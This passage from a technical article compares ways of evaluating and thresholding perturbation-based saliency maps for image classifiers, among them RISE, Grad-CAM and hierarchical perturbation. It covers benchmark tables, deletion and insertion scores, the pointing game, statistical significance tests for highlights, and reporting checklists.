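Elliott and colleagues compared their perceptual-loss search with other approaches, including perturbation methods, on the first 2,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They thresholded the maps by three rules, based on a fraction of the rescaled range, a percentage of the pixels and a multiple of the map's mean. For each method and rule, they tried many settings and reported the best result. The table gives the share of photographs where the box around the largest region had an IoU below 0.5, so lower is better.

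| Method | Fraction of range | Percentage of pixels | Multiple of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual loss, guided by gradients | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Perceptual loss, unguided | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Same search without perceptual loss | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
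| Guided backpropagation | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| NormGrad | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Selective NormGrad | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| RISE | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The guided version of their own method came first or joint first under every rule, but the order of the other methods changed. Integrated Gradients scored four points above excitation backpropagation under the first rule and four points below it under the third. RISE was seven points behind Integrated Gradients under the first rule and level with it under the third. The search without perceptual loss moved from eleventh place to third when the rule changed from a fraction of the range to a percentage of pixels.

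With 2,000 photographs, each figure has a standard error of about 0.01, so many of the one-point gaps may be due to chance. The larger changes are too big to be. The comparison also favoured the winning method somewhat, because Elliott and colleagues used the first 1,000 of these photographs to choose its network layers but ran the other methods with the settings provided.

### Removing or restoring pixels in order

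Deletion and insertion avoid the choice of a single threshold by using every possible one in turn. Each score is the area under the curve of class probability against the share of pixels removed or restored, from 0 to 1. Lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion. If the probability in a deletion test falls in a straight line from 0.8 to zero as the first fifth of the pixels are removed, the area is 0.08. If the same fall takes half the pixels, the area is 0.20.

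Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so neither min-max normalisation nor RISE's positive floor can affect them. They also do not need a hand-drawn outline of the object, so they do not automatically penalise a map for highlighting useful background.

They can disagree about how scattered a good map should be. Elliott and colleagues tested their own maps on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with different amounts of blur:

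| Blur applied to the map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 1 pixel | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| 2.5 pixels | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 5 pixels | 0.12 | 0.63 |

Blurring the maps improved their insertion scores but worsened their deletion scores. A likely reason is that replacing scattered pixels with grey produces a speckled image that confuses the classifier, so the class probability falls quickly even if those pixels held little evidence. Deletion could therefore reward scattered highlights that a reader would see as noise. In the insertion test, restoring scattered pixels to a blurred image does not bring back a recognisable object, while restoring a smooth patch may. RISE, whose maps are smooth, had the best insertion score in the comparison (0.65) but a deletion score of 0.12.

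One baseline in the same test did not use the classifier. It ranked pixels by how much they changed when the photograph was blurred, which mostly picks out edges and texture. It had a higher insertion score (0.59) than plain gradients (0.51), deconvolution (0.56) and guided backpropagation (0.57), and a better deletion score (0.14) than extremal perturbations (0.16). A respectable score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a map reflects what the classifier uses.

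*Does Explainability Transfer?*, the August 2026 benchmark of 13 methods on eight networks, used a related measure called faithfulness correlation. This measure tests whether altering random sets of pixels changes the output more when the map gives those pixels higher values. Average scores ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085, and a statistical test found no reliable difference between the methods.

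The settings may be the cause. Each set contained 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, and there were only 20 sets per image. With 20 pairs of unrelated numbers, the correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23. The benchmark's scores varied from image to image by 0.22 to 0.25, so a score for a single image could be almost entirely due to chance.

### Checking only the brightest point

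The pointing game, which scores a map only by whether its brightest point lies on the object, also needs no threshold.

Even here, a small change in procedure can change which method wins. When Elliott and colleagues ran the game on Pascal VOC photographs at their original size, extremal perturbations came first with 88.0%, ahead of selective NormGrad with 86.0%. When they enlarged the photographs by half, selective NormGrad rose to 90.1% and extremal perturbations fell to 86.4%. On ImageNet, extremal perturbations were last or joint last under all three threshold rules, although that test used different photographs and a different network.

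The 2026 benchmark used the pointing game on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted any point inside the object's box as a hit. The boxes cover 59% of the image on average, and a randomly chosen point scored 0.61. The table compares the perturbation methods with Grad-CAM. The last column gives the benchmark's sparseness score for RISE, which is close to zero when all the pixels in a map have similar values.

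| Network | Occlusion | RISE | LIME | Grad-CAM | Sparseness of RISE maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.034 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.023 |
| Swin-B | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.022 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.023 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.024 |
| MobileViT | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.036 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.033 |
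| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.030 |

RISE scored 0.82 on ResNet-50 and 0.68 on Swin-B, a vision transformer. The gap is wider when measured from the score of a random point, since RISE covered 54% of the distance from there to a perfect score on ResNet-50 but only 18% on Swin-B.

Sampling noise may be part of the reason. RISE's four lowest pointing scores came from the four networks where its maps were flattest. When the object barely stands out, random error can determine which pixel is brightest, and more masks would then improve the score. The benchmark used one random seed and did not test this.

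Preparing the maps may also have moved some of the peaks. The benchmark took the absolute value of every map before rescaling it, which turns negative values in an occlusion map into highlights. A distracting object would therefore become the brightest point if it had the strongest effect.

An energy-based version of the pointing game uses the whole map, measuring the share of its total that falls inside the object's exact outline. A random map averages 0.18. Grad-CAM had a perfect score on Swin-B in the ordinary game but scored 0.51 in this version, so about half of its highlighting lay outside the object. No method exceeded 0.60 on any network. VarGrad, a gradient method, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks, up from four in the ordinary game.

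The benchmark did not compute the energy score for occlusion, RISE or LIME because it would have taken too much computation. RISE's energy score would depend heavily on whether the map kept its positive floor, as its localisation score did in the disconnected grids. RISE's sparseness score of 0.034 on ResNet-50 suggests that the floor was still there, since values spread evenly from 0 to 1 would score about 0.33.

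The sparseness score is a form of the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally a total is distributed. If it is the standard version, no group of pixels can have a share of the total larger than its share of the image plus the coefficient. The average energy score for these RISE maps could then be at most 0.18 + 0.034, or about 0.21, even if every object pixel ranked above every background pixel. The lowest score among the six methods that the benchmark did test on ResNet-50 was 0.44.

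## How can artefacts be reduced without hiding real evidence?

Most remedies for false highlights treat only one cause, and most can also remove evidence the classifier used. The table lists the main remedies, including several from earlier sections.

| Remedy | Cause it treats | Real evidence it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| More random masks | Sampling noise | None, but it takes more classifier runs |
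| Smoothing the map | Scatter between neighbouring places | Small, isolated features |
| Segments that follow edges | Masks that cut through an object | Details inside a segment |
| Coarse-to-fine search | Random sampling and wasted runs | Weak evidence, and features that matter only together |
| Generated fillings | Unusual altered images | Parts the generator can restore |
| Total variation penalty | Isolated spots in optimised masks | Very small objects |
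| Keeping only the largest region | Stray spots after thresholding | Anything the model uses elsewhere |
| Significance threshold | Sampling noise | Evidence too weak to stand out from the noise |

### Segmentation and smoothing

Studies usually compare whole methods, such as RISE and LIME, which differ in several ways at once. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, took the methods apart and recombined the pieces in more than 300 ways. They varied four main things:

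- Segments: a 7 by 7 grid, or about 49 superpixels from a program called SLIC.
- Samples: hiding one segment at a time, hiding all but one, hiding a random selection, or "entropic" sampling, which starts with images that have very few or very many segments hidden.
- Calculation: five rules for turning class scores into values. RISE's rule averages the scores when a segment is visible, PDA's averages the drops when it is hidden, and LIME and SHAP fit linear formulas. The fifth, CIU, works only with the two simplest kinds of sampling.
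- Smoothing: one value for a whole segment, or a separate value for each pixel.

To smooth a map, they computed

pixel value = Σ wₛMₛ / Σ Mₛ

where wₛ is the value of segment s and Mₛ is how strongly hiding that segment alters the pixel. Each segment's mask has soft edges, so a pixel near a border gets a mixture of the values on both sides.

They tested each combination on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, which took close to a billion classifier runs. To calculate their measure, symmetric relevance gain, they covered the pixels in two orders. Covering the least important pixels first should keep the class probability high, and covering the most important first should make it fall quickly. The gain is the average probability in the first case minus the average in the second, so higher is better. The table gives the gain in percentage points, averaged over all the kinds of sampling.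 Every row uses masks softened with Gaussian blur.

| Segments and values | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, one value per segment | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid, smoothed | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC, one value per segment | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC, smoothed | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

Changing both the segments and the smoothing raised the gain by 2.7 to 3.7 points, while changing the rule within a row changed it by at most 1.3 points. The rules probably matter less because they summarise the same classifier runs and the measure depends only on the order of the pixels. With random sampling, PDA and RISE scored the same at every sample size. RISE's lead in the table comes from entropic sampling, where it scored 15.0 against PDA's 9.0 with 400 samples.

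Segmenting the image into superpixels instead of grid cells changes the perturbation runs themselves, because superpixels are less likely to cut through an object. Smoothing then gives different values to pixels that would otherwise have tied.

The number of masks mattered even more than either of these. With random sampling and RISE's rule, the gain rose from 16.0 with 50 masks to 22.9 with 400 and 25.6 with 4,000 or 8,000. The rule also mattered when there were few masks. LIME's rule scored only 6.8 with 50 random masks. It had to estimate up to 49 segment values and a constant from those 50 results, which left almost no spare results to average out the noise.

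These scores do not measure how many highlights each combination produced outside the object. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) warns that common tests of this kind often fail to distinguish real maps from random ones, so a gain of one or two points is modest evidence of a better map.

Smoothing weakens small pieces of evidence as well as small artefacts. Pihlgren and Främling used a blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. If a grid cell 32 pixels wide has a value of 1 and everything around it is 0, this blur lowers the value at the cell's centre to about 0.79. The centre of a square segment 10 pixels wide would fall to about 0.15. If that segment covered the small cross in the X-ray collection, a threshold of 0.2 would remove a correct highlight.

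Averaging the maps from slightly noisy copies of an image may also hide real evidence. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses this technique to clean up gradient-based maps, but notes that the scatter it removes might reflect real features of the model.

### Searching from coarse to fine

A method can avoid random sampling altogether by examining large regions first and looking more closely only where the class score falls. Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, call this hierarchical perturbation. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, it works as follows:

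1. Divide the photograph into 8 by 8 cells. Take each block of 2 by 2 cells in turn, including overlapping ones, and fill it with its own average colour. This gives 49 altered images.
2. Add each drop in the class score to the map at the place that was covered, and ignore any rise.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the lowest and highest values in the map.
4. Halve the width of the cells and repeat, but only for blocks that contain a value at or above the threshold.
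5. Stop when no block qualifies or the blocks reach a minimum size.

On COCO photographs, hierarchical perturbation took 0.94 seconds per map, compared with 25.87 for RISE and 53.4 for extremal perturbations. The brightest point in its maps fell on the object 54.6% of the time, compared with 55.6% for RISE and 55.7% for extremal perturbations. It had the best insertion score of the three (0.68, against 0.65 for RISE and 0.63 for extremal perturbations), but RISE had the best deletion score (0.40, against 0.43 for hierarchical perturbation).

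The method uses no random masks, so two runs give the same map. However, it applies the threshold during the search, before examining any region in detail. In the invented dog photograph, the largest drop was 0.50 and the top-right cell had a drop of 0.12. With rises ignored, the lowest value is 0 and the threshold is 0.25. The search therefore continues on the dog but stops at the top-right cell, even if that cell contains a lead that the classifier uses.

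The search never returns to that cell. Values in the map can only rise, so the threshold cannot fall, and a region below it gets no further runs unless it overlaps a block that still qualifies. The cell's value also shrinks relative to the map's maximum. If later rounds add 0.30 and 0.20 to part of the dog, the highest value becomes 1.00 while the top-right cell stays at 0.12. After min-max normalisation, the cell's value has fallen from 0.24 to 0.12, so a display threshold of 0.2 would hide it.

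A false highlight can also hide real evidence. If the filling causes a drop of 0.50 in one place, real evidence with a drop of 0.20 elsewhere falls below the threshold. Cooper and colleagues chose the halfway point as the threshold because it is sensitive to extreme values, which lets the search narrow quickly, but this also means that a single extreme artefact can shift it.

The method also covers only one place at a time. In the goldfish photograph, none of the fish might stand out, because covering one leaves the others visible. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses features whose combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, which RISE can detect with enough masks.

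In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to find such combinations by scoring whole sets of small regions. They drew many sets of a fixed size, kept those with the highest scores, and drew new sets that resembled them. They also tested large groups of regions as a starting point, which made the early search steadier but could merge parts of the object with background. As with other optimised masks, a search for the highest-scoring set may also favour sets whose shape or filling happens to raise the score.

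Cooper and colleagues found that smoothing the edges of the covered blocks slightly worsened their results, and they suggest that smooth maps may be popular mainly because people like how they look. This does not necessarily contradict Pihlgren and Främling, who used fixed segments and a different measure, but smoothing needs testing with each method.

### Measuring the noise in each place

Before thresholding a map made with random masks, a researcher can calculate the standard error for every cell, which is the typical size of the random error in its value. This indicates how much each value would change in another run. Comparing two complete runs, as in the weather experiment, gives the share of noise in the whole map, but the noise may be larger in some places than in others.

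This doesn't need extra classifier runs. Suppose a RISE map uses 4,000 masks. The researcher can split them into ten batches of 400, make a map from each batch, and subtract the batch's average class score from every cell. An irrelevant cell should now be close to zero instead of sitting on RISE's positive floor. The average of the ten maps is the map to threshold, and for each cell

standard error = standard deviation of the ten values / √10

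Subtracting the average score is essential. In the two-cell example, the lawn had a value of 0.50 with a standard error of about 0.010. Without the subtraction, the lawn would appear to be about 50 standard errors above zero, even though it is irrelevant.

### A threshold with a known error rate

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses that tested many places in its brain, without correcting for the number of tests, found some that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells this experiment and argues that explanations of AI systems need similar safeguards.

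A map with 49 cells has the same problem. The table shows how often chance alone would produce a highlight if the cells were roughly independent, none of them affected the class score, and the errors followed a normal distribution.

| Threshold above zero | Chance for one cell | Chance for at least one of 49 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1.64 standard errors | 5% | 92% |
| 2 standard errors | 2.3% | 68% |
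| 3.1 standard errors | 0.1% | About 5% |

The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false highlight at 5% by limiting each cell's chance to about 0.05 / 49, or 0.001. This gives the threshold of 3.1 standard errors.

That figure assumes that the standard errors are known accurately. Ten batches give only a rough estimate, and allowing for this raises the threshold to about 4.3. With 50 batches of 80 masks, the threshold is about 3.3.

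A RISE map contains 50,176 pixels, but the values of neighbouring pixels rise and fall together, so a threshold that treats every pixel as independent would be too strict. Researchers can instead shuffle the class scores among the masks, which breaks any link between what was visible and how the classifier responded. They make a map from the shuffled scores, record its highest value, and repeat this many times. They then set the threshold at the level that only 5% of these highest values exceed. This accounts for the correlation between pixels and needs no further classifier runs.

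Even a few shuffles can be informative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that the smallest possible p-value from B random comparisons is 1 / (B + 1). A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05, although a few hundred shuffles would give a steadier threshold.

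Strict thresholds hide weak evidence. If a region the classifier uses is 0.03 above the floor and the standard error is 0.010, the region is 3 standard errors above the floor and would miss the threshold slightly more than half the time. Using four times as many masks would halve the standard error and put the same region 6 standard errors above the floor. Because a cell below the threshold may still matter to the classifier, a display could use a neutral colour to mark it as undecided rather than irrelevant.

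This procedure controls only sampling noise, not errors caused by altering the image. Sliding occlusion, for example, uses no random masks, so every repeat gives the same map and every standard error is zero. In the invented dog photograph, the drop of 0.12 at top right would therefore pass any test based on standard error, whether a lead or the grey square caused it. With RISE, using more masks would likewise make an error caused by the baseline look more certain.

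Errors from altered images need other checks, such as changing the baseline, or other remedies. Qiu and colleagues, for example, give less weight to images that look abnormal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates random error from deeper problems. One is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same results equally well, which better error estimates alone cannot resolve.

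### Maps from a randomised model

Another check is to replace the classifier's learned weights with random ones and make the map again. A highlight that remains probably does not depend on what the classifier learned. Koprolin and colleagues used this check on the methods they adapted to the weather model, and the learned patterns disappeared from the maps. They tested only nine variants of their cases, mostly with one setting per method, and describe the results as preliminary.

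The two maps need the same colour scale. A randomised classifier may give nearly the same probability whatever the mask shows, and min-max normalising its map separately would then turn the remaining sampling noise into highlights.

This check also misses many artefacts caused by altered images. For example, a classifier can mistake a photograph full of black squares for a maze only if it has learned what mazes look like. Randomising the weights removes that confusion along with everything else the classifier has learned, so the false highlight seems real because it disappears as a real one would.

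Deleting every highlight that appears in both the trained classifier's map and the untrained network's map would be a mistake. The untrained network may respond to a strong edge because the pixels change so much there, but the trained classifier may use the same edge to recognise the object. Comparing the sizes of the two responses would preserve more of this evidence.

### Published significance tests

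Several published tests attach a p-value to a highlight, but they do not all test the same thing. The closest to the procedure above is MeTFA, from Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*. It adds slight random noise to the photograph, makes a new map, and repeats this ten times by default. It then counts how often each pixel exceeds a threshold h. If a pixel's typical value were exactly h, each map would have an even chance of exceeding it, so

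p = the chance of at least k heads in N coin tosses

where N is the number of maps and k is the number in which the pixel exceeds h. With ten maps, nine must exceed h to pass at the 5% level. MeTFA colours pixels that are reliably above h as important and pixels that are reliably below it as unimportant, and leaves the rest undecided.

The 5% level applies to each pixel separately. The probability of nine or more heads in ten tosses is about 1.1%, so if 49 independent cells all had typical values exactly at h, the chance of at least one false pass would be about 41%. Correcting for 49 cells lowers the level to 0.05 / 49, or about 0.00102. All ten maps would then have to agree, because the chance of ten heads is 0.00098. The same correction for 50,176 separate pixels would require at least 20 maps.

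The choice of h still matters. MeTFA sets it by splitting the values into a low group and a high group, much as Otsu's method does. A pixel that passes the test is therefore reliably in the high group, but it does not necessarily affect the classifier.

MeTFA can also average the middle values from the ten maps into a steadier map. For RISE with 1,000 masks on DenseNet-169, this lowered the average standard deviation between maps from 0.116 to about 0.050. More masks alone might have done as well, because MeTFA used ten times as many classifier runs, and plain averaging of ten independent maps should reduce pure sampling noise to about 32% of its former size. On VGG16, the steadier RISE maps had slightly worse insertion (0.551 against 0.556) and deletion (0.177 against 0.155) scores than the original maps.

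A test on street scenes gives better evidence that MeTFA can remove noise without removing all the useful background. The model labelled every pixel of a scene, and an existing method, GridSaliency, highlighted the surroundings that supported each label. MeTFA kept about 40% of the highlighted surroundings for "rider", but only 8% for cars and 2% for trees. Gan and colleagues expected this, because a bicycle helps to identify a rider, while cars and trees are recognisable on their own. The remaining pixels were enough to preserve more than 99% of the model's response, but the model may also have used some of the surroundings that MeTFA removed.

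If a method selects a region because it looks unusual, testing whether it is unusual gives a misleadingly strong result. Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, correct for this by comparing the result only with outcomes in which the method would have selected the same region. They thresholded class activation maps of brain scans and compared the average brightness of each resulting region with that of the same place in a healthy person's scan.

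For a scan without a tumour, an ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.00, which would wrongly suggest a real abnormality, while the corrected test gave 0.43. For a scan with a tumour, both tests gave 0.00. The corrected test helps a doctor judge whether the scan contains something unusual, but it does not check whether the classifier used the region. It could also miss evidence in texture or shape that leaves the average brightness unchanged.

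*Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (2023) instead compares the highlighted pixels with the rest of the same image. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) extends the approach to networks that process graphs (sets of connected points), comparing the average features of the highlighted points with those of the others. Both methods still test the input, not the classifier's response to a perturbation.

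According to Miwa and colleagues, *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (2019) tests whether replacing an image region with plausible alternative content changes the classifier's prediction more than expected. An image with n pixels has 2ⁿ possible regions, too many to test, so a person or an object detector first chooses a few candidates. The method does not test evidence outside those candidates, and Miwa and colleagues object that choosing them from the image reintroduces selection bias.

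### What to report

Readers can judge a binarised map only if they know how the researcher made it. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item reporting checklist for attribution methods, numbered R1 to R10. The table compares the checklist with what a reader needs to know about a perturbation-based map.

| Information | Place in the checklist |
|---|---|
| Raw class score or probability | R1 |
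| Pixels, grid cells or superpixels | R2 |
| Normalisation, smoothing and threshold | R2 |
| Baseline | R3 |
| How masks hide parts of the image, including the share left visible | R4 and R5 |
| Number of masks, random seeds and variation between runs | R7 |
| Result with a randomised model or randomised data | R8 |
| Original minimum and maximum of the map | No specific item |
| Results over a range of thresholds | No specific item |

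The other items cover the mathematical properties of the method (R6), at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability (R9), and known weaknesses (R10). Sarpong and Commey present the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

R2 is the most relevant item for binarisation, but it is easy to answer too briefly. In the checklist's own example for an image classifier, the R2 entry includes only the fact that the values are for individual pixels, and omits the normalisation and whether there was a threshold.

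Using a single baseline to fill removed pixels can also give a misleading result. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* compared four networks, each with an explanation method suited to it, on maps of defects in semiconductor wafers. When the deletion test filled removed pixels with zeros, one network's explanations scored 0.211 and the others scored between 0.432 and 0.525, where lower is better. When the test filled them with blur, the order reversed.

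*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) tests four ways of hiding parts of breast MRI scans: replacing them with very dark values, very bright values, or the scan's own minimum, and removing patches from the model's calculations. It also calculates 95% confidence intervals for the results, but these describe variation between scans. A study with random masks would still need repeat runs to show the noise in each map.

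Reporting results over a range of thresholds takes little extra space. For the nine-cell dog photograph, a caption could say that the dog's two cells remain highlighted up to thresholds of 0.50 and 0.35, and the top-right cell up to 0.12. Readers can then see that the top-right highlight is much weaker and appears only at low thresholds. For a map made with random masks, the range could start at the threshold that allows a 5% chance of any false highlight, and cells below it could be marked as undecided.
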